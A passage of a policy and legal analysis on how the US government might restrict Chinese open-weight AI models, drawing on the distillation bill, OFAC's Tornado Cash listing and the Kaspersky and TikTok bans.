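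On the day the weights came out, 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict open models that are already available worldwide and asking for "proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic did not. Many of the signatories save money by building on Chinese models, and the cloud companies among them earn money by hosting open ones. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because it sells closed models and had told lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models. The letter did not mention China, which made it easier to sign but left the administration's main complaint unanswered.

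Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* acknowledges that a ban can't recall downloaded weights but argues that the risks are real. Running K3 on an American server keeps the user's data out of China, but it doesn't remove any political slant or security weakness in the model. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The article recommends that the government test Chinese models quickly, turn the results into standards, and then use them to restrict particular developers or uses. It also supports tighter chip controls and sanctions for distillation.

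*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes stricter testing but milder measures against China. Every capable model, whatever its origin, would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before its developer could sell it in the United States. For open weights, the rule would have to apply to hosts and sellers, since Moonshot can publish in China without taking any test. Testing can be quick, as US and British testers showed by publishing a joint assessment of K3 within days. US testers also examined R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

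Testing is the better first step. It would help American companies choose models even if the government never restricted any, and it would give a later restriction a much better chance in court. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models, among other work. Tests cannot settle the distillation dispute, though, because a model may pass every safety test and still have gained part of its ability by training on the answers of another company's model.

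### The October sanctions and the distillation bill

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over stolen AI technology, but none was a well-known publisher of models. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names them as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023. In January 2026 a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing Google's AI trade secrets, but a judge threw out the espionage counts and sentenced him to a year in prison. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake in the company.

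The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out the terms for the MiraclePlus partnerships. They block all the partnerships' property, prohibit all transactions with them except imports of goods, and bar US persons from buying significant amounts of the partnerships' shares or debt. OFAC put the partnerships on a separate list, not the SDN List, although the blocking is nearly as complete. Companies with existing ties to the partnerships have until 19 January 2027 to wind down those ties.

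Using the act against Moonshot would be harder. Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024) explains that the act requires a "significant" theft of trade secrets that contributes, or is reasonably likely to lead, to a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or economic stability. Ding took confidential files from his employer, whereas a developer that distils an Anthropic model collects answers that the company sells to any customer, which are hard to call secret. Using them to train a competitor may break Anthropic's terms of service, but that would be a breach of contract rather than trade secret theft. The government would have a better argument if Moonshot had used fake accounts to extract something that Anthropic hides from customers, such as a model's full reasoning.

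A bill in Congress would avoid this difficulty by naming distillation directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. As *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes it, the bill would work in stages:

- Within 180 days the government would identify foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the networks that sold them fraudulent accounts.
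- Their names would go on a public list of attackers.
- The Entity List committee would vote on whether to add each of them.
- The president could block their property under IEEPA but would not have to.

That last choice would let the president bargain, since he could withhold sanctions from a laboratory that stopped. It would also allow a repeat of the DeepSeek case, in which officials reached a conclusion but the administration did not act on it. The public list would at least make such a delay visible. In mid-2026 the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

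A day after the committee acted, OSTP issued a memo promising to share information with American developers and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Even a well-enforced law would have trouble stopping distillation from spreading once one laboratory publishes a distilled model, because others can learn from that model without querying an American company's model.

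### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of how Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere use Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen compared the models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They think models will be harder to remove because renamed copies are hard to trace. The Homeland Security Committee also cited a series of breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

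The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the main ones:

- Start an American open-weight initiative.
- Set a standard for where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other parts inside a product.
- Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
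- Test Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen also want American developers of open models to have access to federal computing resources, and want government agencies to use these developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

None of these measures would stop an ordinary business from downloading K3. The chairmen seem to accept that companies choose Chinese models for good commercial reasons and will keep doing so until a comparable American model exists. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese. A subsidy for American open models would probably reduce the use of Chinese models more than a warning would, though it would take longer and cost the government more.

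A bill of materials would make the other recommendations easier to carry out. Without one, a federal agency cannot reliably tell whether a contractor's product contains a modified Qwen. But a bill of materials depends on each supplier in the chain being honest about which model it started from, and modified weights carry no reliable record of their origin.

### Chinese retaliation and Beijing's own limits

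China has shown that it will respond to US listings with restrictions of its own. On 22 June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that this was a response to Washington adding more Chinese firms to its list of companies linked to China's military. The ban also applies to anyone in a third country who passes the Chinese goods on to these companies, much as US export rules apply to American goods abroad.

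American carmakers, chipmakers and defence companies depend on Chinese rare earths. If BIS published DeepSeek's entry together with the hundred or so others, Beijing would probably respond on a larger scale than it did in June. That would hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI, and the weights would stay online. The risk of retaliation makes Kessler's caution about DeepSeek easier to understand, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out a drone supplier that US companies may be serving without knowing it.

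Each government also holds back some measures in return for the other doing the same. On 9 November BIS published a notice extending its suspension of the rule on majority-owned affiliates until 10 January 2027. The same day, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), Beijing announced it would suspend measures against some American companies for another two months. Ten days later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and took a warm tone. BIS nevertheless restricted rented chips that week. Beijing had responded to the October sanctions only with "firm opposition" and a promise of unspecified "necessary measures". The administration has evidently been willing to risk some Chinese anger over chips and over a convicted engineer's start-up, but so far not over a leading laboratory.

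Beijing may itself limit the spread of Chinese weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Chinese regulators already screen models, mainly for political content, before developers offer them to the public in China, and could adapt that procedure. They could order Moonshot not to publish K4, which no one in Washington has the power to do.

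Such an order would work against the aims of China's State Council, which wants the country's open-source AI to have "international influence". It would also leave American companies that had built on Kimi with an ageing model and no free successor, which is one of the risks the House chairmen describe. Those companies could keep running K3, because neither a Chinese nor an American order could recall copies already on their machines.

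## Tornado Cash and GitHub: sanctions applied to published code

In August 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash, a piece of open-source software, on the SDN List, the closest precedent for listing a publisher of open weights. GitHub, the US site where most open-source projects keep their code, removed the software almost at once. OFAC later said that Americans could publish the code, an appeals court ruled against the listing, and the Treasury withdrew it. By then, use of the software had fallen by roughly three quarters, although copies of the code stayed online throughout.

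### What OFAC listed

Tornado Cash let cryptocurrency owners deposit a fixed sum in a shared pool on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, and later withdraw the same sum to a new address. A mathematical proof showed that the person withdrawing had made one of the deposits but did not reveal which one, so outsiders could not easily connect the new address to the one used for the deposit.

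The pools ran as smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when a user sends them money or instructions. The developers, who included Roman Storm and two Russians, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, released the first in 2019. A year later they gave up their power to change the pool contracts, in a ceremony that more than 1,100 people joined. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, the appeal decision on the listing, Judge Willett (2024) calls the resulting programs "immutable" because nobody can alter them or switch them off.

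OFAC listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The reason given in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) was that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The listing covered the project's website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. It did not mention the GitHub repository that held the source code.

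### Six weeks without the official repository

GitHub removed the repository anyway and suspended the developers' accounts. Semenov asked on Twitter whether writing open-source code was now illegal. According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), GitHub said that trade laws require it to restrict blocked persons and anyone using the site on their behalf, and that it checks sanctions carefully so that users are not affected "beyond what is required by law".

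Other users' copies of the code remained on GitHub. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, reposted a copy there. The digital rights group EFF represented him and asked OFAC to explain what the listing covered.

In guidance published on 13 September, OFAC said US persons could copy the code and put it online for others to view, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts" (quoted in EFF, 2023). They still could not transact with Tornado Cash, for example by paying money into a pool. GitHub restored the repositories in read-only form later that month, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*.

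The guidance covered the code in its existing form. EFF complains that OFAC did not address people who wanted to develop the code further or use parts of it in another project, and never explained what the "additional facts" might be. Similar guidance on model weights would leave out fine-tuning, which is why many companies choose open models.

### The Fifth Circuit's ruling on property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled against them in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on appeal on 26 November 2024.

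The users argued that IEEPA's power to block foreign property did not apply, because Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, the pool contracts were not property, and Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The appeals court decided only the property question, which was enough to settle the case. It gave no special weight to OFAC's definition of property, because the Supreme Court had ruled five months earlier that judges must determine the best reading of a statute themselves.

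Willett wrote that property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own, and that an owner can stop others from using it. After the ceremony in 2020, nobody could stop anyone from using the pool contracts, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money even with the sanctions in force.

The Treasury relied on OFAC's regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a person can own everything else on OFAC's long list of examples, so these two words must also refer to things that a person can own. In any case the programs were neither contracts nor services:

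- A contract needs at least two parties, and nobody was on the other side of a deposit. The district court had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it.
- A service involves human effort. The pool contracts were lines of code, which made them tools for providing a service.

The Treasury also compared the programs to patents and copyrights. The court rejected the comparison because patents and copyrights have owners who can profit from them, while the evidence did not show that Tornado Cash earned anything from the pool contracts.

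The ruling protects only software that nobody controls, and Willett noted that the developers could still disconnect the contracts they had kept the power to change. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was the kind of organisation OFAC can list, and it did not consider free speech because the users had not appealed on that ground. Willett accepted that uncontrollable software can do real harm but thought that only Congress could extend the 1977 statute to cover such software.

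### The delisting and the developers

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the SDN List on 21 March 2025. It called the removal discretionary and did not admit that the listing had been unlawful. The following month, the district court held that the listing was unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Semenov, whom OFAC had listed by name in August 2023, stayed on the list.

The criminal cases continued separately. Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev, who lived in the Netherlands, two days after OFAC's announcement. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm, who lives in the United States, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and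 sanctions charges. Semenov had not appeared in a US court by then.

Where the two foreign developers lived mattered more than the US listing. The Netherlands prosecuted Pertsev under its own law, and Semenov avoided trial by staying out of US reach. An engineer at Moonshot who stays in China has little to fear from a US indictment, but would risk arrest by attending a conference in California. Both convictions also concerned moving other people's money. Publishing model weights involves nothing closely equivalent, so prosecutors would need another offence, such as theft of trade secrets.

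### What happened to use of the service

Every deposit and withdrawal appears on a public blockchain, so researchers could measure the listing's effect unusually well. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly Tornado Cash activity on the Ethereum blockchain before and after the listing, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Total transactions fell 72%.

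Other researchers found larger falls. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) tracked deposits for the first eight weeks and found a drop of about 83%. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) studied Ethereum and two other blockchains up to June 2025 and reported a fall of more than 90% on each within a month.

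The 72% is probably the best estimate of the lasting change on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues use a pre-sanctions baseline that averages more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week. But they count only about 202,000 deposits there in the software's whole history. At the baseline rate, it would have taken about a year to reach that total, so the baseline looks like it reflects a busy period rather than the long-run average.

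They also acknowledge that they had no similar unsanctioned service to compare with Tornado Cash. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in the months before August 2022, so some users might have left anyway. But activity dropped sharply on all three blockchains in the week of the announcement, so the listing very likely caused most of the decline.

The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. In a New York Fed study, Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered to their earlier levels or higher in all but the largest pool. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months and then kept shrinking, but their own transaction counts imply a smaller drop. Deposits minus withdrawals leave about 148,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, in the pools in June 2025, down from an earlier level of a little over 200,000.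 Those counts are closer to the New York Fed's findings, though they still show a real loss. Many people seem to have stopped using Tornado Cash while a smaller group left large sums in it.

Some of that group may have been new users. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about $63 million in ether, and only 75 of them had made a deposit before the sanctions. But anyone can create a new address in seconds, so many of the rest could have belonged to earlier users who had become more careful.

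Use of Tornado Cash did not recover after its delisting in March 2025. New users were still rare when the data ended three months later, though that is a short time for a recovery.

### Why use fell when the code was still available

The listing barely interrupted access to the code. The official repository was unavailable for about six weeks, but other copies stayed up and the pool contracts never stopped working. The service became harder to use, however, because the main Tornado Cash websites went offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions with the listed addresses. According to Blockworks' *Treasury’s Tornado Cash Sanctions Have Companies Stepping Back From Users*, companies began suspending accounts and freezing assets within hours of the listing.

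Activity fell just as steeply on the two blockchains with weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that wallet programs apply the same compliance software to every blockchain they support, so a US listing affects users everywhere. Ollama and LM Studio are similar shared tools for open models. If their makers removed a blocked company's models from their menus, users in Brazil as well as Texas would lose a convenient way to get them.

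Tornado Cash also depends on other users in a way that an open model does not. It hides a payment among other people's payments, so each person who leaves makes it less useful to the rest. Someone running Kimi K3 on their own servers would get the same answers even if every other user stopped. In Fortune (2022), Brito predicted that somebody would re-release the Tornado Cash code under a new name, but that the copy would need time to attract deposits. A renamed copy of K3 would work fully on the first day.

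Listing Moonshot would therefore probably cut use of K3 by less than 72%. Use would fall most in hosted inference, where users reach the model through a few US companies, much as they reached Tornado Cash through exchanges and wallets.

### GitHub in 2019 and Linux in 2024

GitHub had applied sanctions more carefully three years earlier. In July 2019 it restricted users in Iran, Syria, Crimea, Cuba and North Korea, all of which were under broad US sanctions. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) explains that developers in these places lost access to private repositories but could still use and contribute to public ones. Some complained that they'd had no chance to download their private work first.

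This division follows the law fairly well, because public code is published and may qualify as informational material, while storing a customer's private files is a service. In 2022 GitHub could not apply the same rule as easily, because the blocked party had the same name as the code.

The restrictions on Iran ended in January 2021, when GitHub announced a licence from OFAC. GitHub says it now offers developers in Iran both public and private services, free and paid. A US host could ask OFAC for similar permission to keep serving a blocked laboratory. But GitHub's licence came about eighteen months after it imposed the restrictions, and Zhipu now replaces its models every few months, so few people might still want a model by the time a host had permission for it.

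Sanctions have also affected who can maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from the list of maintainers, who review and approve changes to their parts of the kernel. He cited only "various compliance requirements". Another senior developer, James Bottomley, later explained that nobody could be a maintainer while working for a company on the SDN List or one owned or controlled by a listed company. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision.

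The code these developers had already written stayed in the kernel, and people in Russia could still download all of it, but the developers lost their formal role in producing the next version. OFAC similarly reads the informational materials exemption as protecting finished work but not help in creating new work.

Open models depend on this kind of cooperation too. A laboratory's engineers often send code to vLLM and similar projects so that a new model runs on release day. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, American maintainers might refuse such contributions for K4. Moonshot could still release the model, but users might wait days or weeks for someone unconnected with Moonshot to write the missing code.

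### Whether a weight file is a blocked company's property

If OFAC listed Moonshot, the ruling in *Van Loon* would give a US host only limited help. Moonshot controls its Hugging Face page and can delete the files there. It also claims a copyright, which it licenses on conditions, and Willett gave copyrights as an example of things that people own. The separate agreement that Moonshot requires from large hosts is an ordinary two-party contract. A court would very probably treat both the copyright and the agreement as property.

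Copies held by other people are a harder question. Moonshot cannot recall or change them, so they resemble the pool contracts. But IEEPA covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest", and a copyright owner keeps some rights over licensed copies. OFAC could argue that those rights count as an interest.

The host's best reply is that US copyright may not protect weights, because the law requires a human author and a training program sets their values. The question is unsettled. If weights have no copyright, Moonshot can't exclude others from using a published copy, and the reasoning in *Van Loon* fits that copy fairly well.

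Licence terms could therefore affect how easily OFAC can restrict a model. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so it keeps the copyright but gives up nearly all control over copies. Moonshot keeps more control over large businesses' use of K3 under that model's licence, and OFAC could block each right that Moonshot keeps.

A host in New York, such as Hugging Face, would also have to persuade a different court, because Fifth Circuit rulings bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

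### Whether hosting is a prohibited service

Keeping Moonshot's own account open would be a service to a blocked company, regardless of who owns the files. Hosting copies uploaded by unrelated users is safer, and the case for it is stronger because OFAC told Americans they could copy the Tornado Cash code and put it online. A US user who uploads K3 independently is therefore in nearly the same position as Green.

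Hugging Face could adopt a compromise similar to GitHub's read-only repositories by locking Moonshot out of Moonshot's page, removing links to the company's paid service and leaving the finished files available. GitHub did something similar after OFAC's guidance and seems to have had no trouble as a result. But that guidance concerned one case, and OFAC could be stricter with a company that earns money from its models.

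If weights qualify, the informational materials exemption would support such an arrangement regardless of who owns the file. The exemption went largely untested in Tornado Cash, because OFAC did not mention it in its answer about copying code and the Fifth Circuit did not need to consider it after deciding the property question.

### Why platforms remove more than the law requires

GitHub said it did only what the law required when it took down the Tornado Cash code. Five weeks later, OFAC confirmed that Americans could publish the same code. EFF notes that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, thought it had to take everything down despite its ample legal staff.

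Financial risk explains much of hosts' caution. OFAC can fine a company that broke the rules unknowingly, and in 2025 the maximum was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A free repository earns its host almost nothing, so a cautious lawyer will recommend removing it until OFAC gives a clear answer, which it has no deadline to do.

Users also have little power to contest a removal. The First Amendment restricts the government, and a private company can remove anything from its own site. EFF told the court that the listing had chilled the developers' speech and that officials could have dealt with the illegal transactions without affecting the repository. Such an argument can succeed only against the government, and litigation is slow. The six users in *Van Loon* won more than two years after the listing.

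GitHub's policy states that its public site cannot restrict access to a repository by country. Because of this technical limit, GitHub could obey an order restricting foreign downloads only by removing the file for everyone.

Companies that dealt less directly with customers were less cautious. Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, while the businesses that assemble transactions into Ethereum blocks reacted less. Several large block builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions only after the district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two others then produced more than half of the blocks that still included those transactions. The service kept running, but its dependence on so few willing firms made it more fragile than its design suggested.

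The same would probably happen with weights. Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would act first, since they deal directly with the developer and have the most to lose. Smaller hosts would wait for a ruling or a warning letter, and a few would be enough to keep the file available. OFAC could prevent much of the unnecessary removal by publishing guidance on finished weights the day it announced a listing, but officials who wanted Americans to stop using Chinese models might prefer to leave the hosts uncertain.

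## Kaspersky and TikTok: barring foreign software from US distribution

The Commerce Department can bar a foreign product from the US market without sanctioning the company that makes it. It first used this power in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Seven months later it banned Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, extending the power to a whole category of products. Congress passed a separate law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2024. Similar measures could push a Chinese AI model off American hosts and cloud services. They would work much less well against copies that people have already downloaded, because those copies don't need a company to keep running or updating them, as Kaspersky and TikTok did.

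### From review to prohibition

In a May 2019 order, President Trump declared an emergency under IEEPA over technology from foreign adversaries and gave the Commerce Secretary power to prohibit transactions in it. The ICTS rules carry out the order, and an office within BIS administers them.

Under the eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions*, a transaction is any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in or use of information and communications technology, including software updates and the hosting of applications for consumers to download. Importation includes electronic transmission, so an American who downloads a file from Beijing imports it.

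The rules also cover free software. When BIS finalised them in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2024), it declined to limit "dealing in" to financial transactions because some foreign technology arrives as a free service. It also rejected commenters' requests to exempt information in the public domain, so these rules have no equivalent to the exclusion that keeps published weights outside export controls. AI is among the technologies that BIS may review.

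The technology must come from someone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The eCFR's *§ 791.4 Determination of foreign adversaries* lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Secretary can change the list without notice. A company qualifies if it is headquartered in one of those countries or if someone there controls it, even through a large minority stake. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek qualify because they are Chinese companies.

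Commerce must go through several steps before it bans anything:

1. The Secretary reviews the transaction and decides whether it poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk, such as sabotage of US systems or harm to national security.
2. Other departments have 21 days to comment. The Secretary can go ahead even if they object.
3. The Secretary issues an initial determination, and the company has 30 days to contest it or propose safeguards.
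4. The Secretary seeks the other departments' agreement and issues a final determination, normally within 180 days of the initial one.

The Secretary can depart from this procedure if following it would probably cause extraordinary harm to national security. Anyone who violates a final determination faces the same IEEPA penalties as someone who violates sanctions, including up to 20 years in prison if the violation is wilful.

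### The Kaspersky decision

The Kaspersky case took nearly three years. The Justice Department referred the company to Commerce in August 2021, and Commerce issued a subpoena in May 2022, an initial determination in October 2023 and the ban in June 2024. Zhipu releases new models every few months, so a case about one model could easily end after the model has been replaced. An order covering everything a developer makes would avoid that problem.

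The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) was based on what the Russian government could make Kaspersky do, and did not depend on proof that the company had sabotaged anyone. A Russian company held the rights to the software, and the founder and majority owner lived in Russia. Russian law requires such companies to help the FSB, the country's security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute that the law applied to it.

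BIS then considered what the FSB could gain. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine. Kaspersky's products also sent data about suspicious files and users' devices to the company for analysis. Kaspersky's engineers could insert a flaw through an update or withhold updates from chosen customers. These risks did not depend on how well the software caught viruses. Kaspersky offered to change its US operations and staffing, but BIS rejected the offer because employees in Russia would still have had access.

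From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with US persons for the banned products. From 29 September, it could no longer supply updates in the United States or run its data-collection network there, and the order barred anyone in the United States from reselling the software, building it into another product or licensing it for either purpose. That ban covered "white-labelled" products, which carry another company's name, and software that Kaspersky had made only "in part".

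Existing users could keep the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) urged them to switch but said they would face no legal penalties, according to its *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). They could also download and install updates manually, according to IT Brew's *Kaspersky offers US clients six months of free antivirus updates* (2024). BIS could have banned use as well, since the rules treat "use" as a transaction. It probably didn't need to, because antivirus software soon loses most of its value without automatic updates.

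BIS's ICTS order exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, training and consulting where these were "purely informational or educational in nature". BIS also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, and OFAC froze the assets of a dozen executives. Only the ICTS order closed the US market, since the other two measures did not stop Americans from installing Kaspersky's antivirus program.

The order also affected users abroad. Google removed Kaspersky's apps from its Play store worldwide before the September deadline. TechRadar's *Google officially kicks Kaspersky antivirus software app off the Play Store* quotes a Google statement that gives the US restrictions as the reason. *After USA ban*, from the German news site heise online, reports Kaspersky's complaint that the restrictions had no significant legal effect outside the United States. Kaspersky directed customers to the app stores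 of Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, where Android users abroad could still get the program.

### A category instead of a company: connected vehicles

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same powers to regulate a type of technology, so it did not have to investigate each supplier. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bans certain hardware and software from US passenger cars if their maker has a specified link to China or Russia. It covers hardware that connects a car to outside networks, and software for such connections or for automated driving. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, which gives manufacturers time to find other suppliers.

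A category rule is harder to escape than an order against one company because it applies to new Chinese suppliers from their first day. BIS also finished this rule less than eleven months after first asking for public comment, much faster than it finished the Kaspersky case. But a category rule has to define the technology precisely, and this rule's exclusions show what a similar rule for AI models might look like.

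One exclusion in the connected vehicle rule covers open-source software, unless somebody has modified it "for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared" the result, according to the text quoted in Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025). BIS thus decided that openly available code did not need the same restriction, even when Chinese programmers had written it. Model weights fit this exclusion badly because the rule describes open-source software as having human-readable source code that users are free to modify and redistribute. A weight file is not human-readable, and K3's licence limits what large hosts may do with it.

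Another exclusion covers software components made before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. The same clause in a rule for AI models would exempt any model published before the cut-off, since a weight file doesn't change unless somebody edits it.

Carmakers can also ask BIS to permit a particular transaction if they can reduce the risk. BIS can supervise these transactions because few companies sell cars in the United States and every imported car goes through customs. But anyone can download a model, and BIS has no checkpoint like customs for downloads.

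### TikTok in 2020

The first attempts to ban TikTok failed because of the informational materials exemption. In August 2020 Trump issued orders against TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat, relying on IEEPA and the 2019 technology emergency. The Commerce Department then told app stores to stop offering TikTok from late September and US companies to stop hosting it or carrying its traffic from 12 November.

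Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to start, and the remaining restrictions in December. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia had already blocked the November restrictions in a suit by three TikTok creators.

The government argued that it was regulating business services, such as hosting, and not the videos themselves. Both judges rejected this argument because the exemption bars the president from regulating informational materials "directly or indirectly". TikTok's users exchanged films, photographs and news, which the statute lists as examples, and a ban on the services they needed would have stopped that exchange.

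A third judge, Laurel Beeler in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the WeChat ban on First Amendment grounds. For many Chinese-speaking Americans, WeChat had no real substitute, so the ban could have cut off much of their communication.

These were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court reviewed them. In June 2021 President Biden withdrew the orders and had Commerce review foreign-adversary apps under the ICTS rules instead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Information and Communications Technology and Services*. The ICTS rules are also based on IEEPA, so the exemption still applies. Kaspersky was a poor case for testing it, because an antivirus program that collects data and constantly receives updates looks much more like a service than a publication.

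### The 2024 statute and the Supreme Court

In April 2024 Congress avoided the exemption by passing a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The exemption limits only the president's powers under IEEPA, so it does not restrict a new statute.

The act named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. From 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance sold the app, US app stores could not distribute or update it for American users, and internet hosts could not help others do so. The ban also covered the app's source code. Users could legally keep the app. A company that violated the act could owe $5,000 for each user who got or kept access as a result. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion, which explains why Apple and Google did not wait to see whether the government would enforce the law.

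The Supreme Court upheld the act on 17 January 2025, with no justice dissenting. It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden much more speech than necessary. The justices accepted that the government could stop China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million Americans. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court found the data concern sufficient. It stressed that the ruling was narrow and relied on TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control.

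The decision gives limited support to a ban on downloaded weights, because an American company can run K3 on its own machines without sending data to Moonshot. The government would need another reason, such as hidden weaknesses in the code the model writes. A ban based on the model's political answers would be much harder to defend, because it would target the content of speech.

TikTok shut down its US service on the evening of 18 January and restored it the next day, after President-elect Trump promised not to punish the companies that supported it. On 20 January Trump delayed enforcement to allow time for a sale. He also signed a separate trade order that day that appeared to prepare for more restrictions on Chinese technology, according to *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025). Apple and Google restored the app to their stores on 13 February. Trump extended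 the delay several times, and in January 2026 a joint venture with majority non-Chinese ownership took over the US business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

The law kept TikTok out of the app stores for less than four weeks and offline for less than a day, but it led to a change of ownership because ByteDance wanted to keep earning money from American users. Moonshot would have less to lose from a ban on free downloads.

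### Whose speech rights are at stake

Moonshot itself could not rely on the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Congress had required groups that received US money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not impose this condition on American groups, but in 2020 it allowed the condition for their foreign affiliates because these were legally separate organisations. A Moonshot subsidiary in California would have a stronger First Amendment claim, but only for its own speech.

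Americans who want to read foreign material have rights even when its publisher has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. One of the plaintiffs, Corliss Lamont, had been sent the *Peking Review*, a magazine from Beijing. The Court found that having to ask would deter people from receiving such material.

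An American researcher could make a similar argument about K3, and it would be stronger against a complete ban than against the small burden in *Lamont*. But the magazine in that case was plainly speech, and the government would argue that a weight file is a tool and that a ban concerns what the tool does. If a court treated the file as both speech and a tool, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in TikTok's case.

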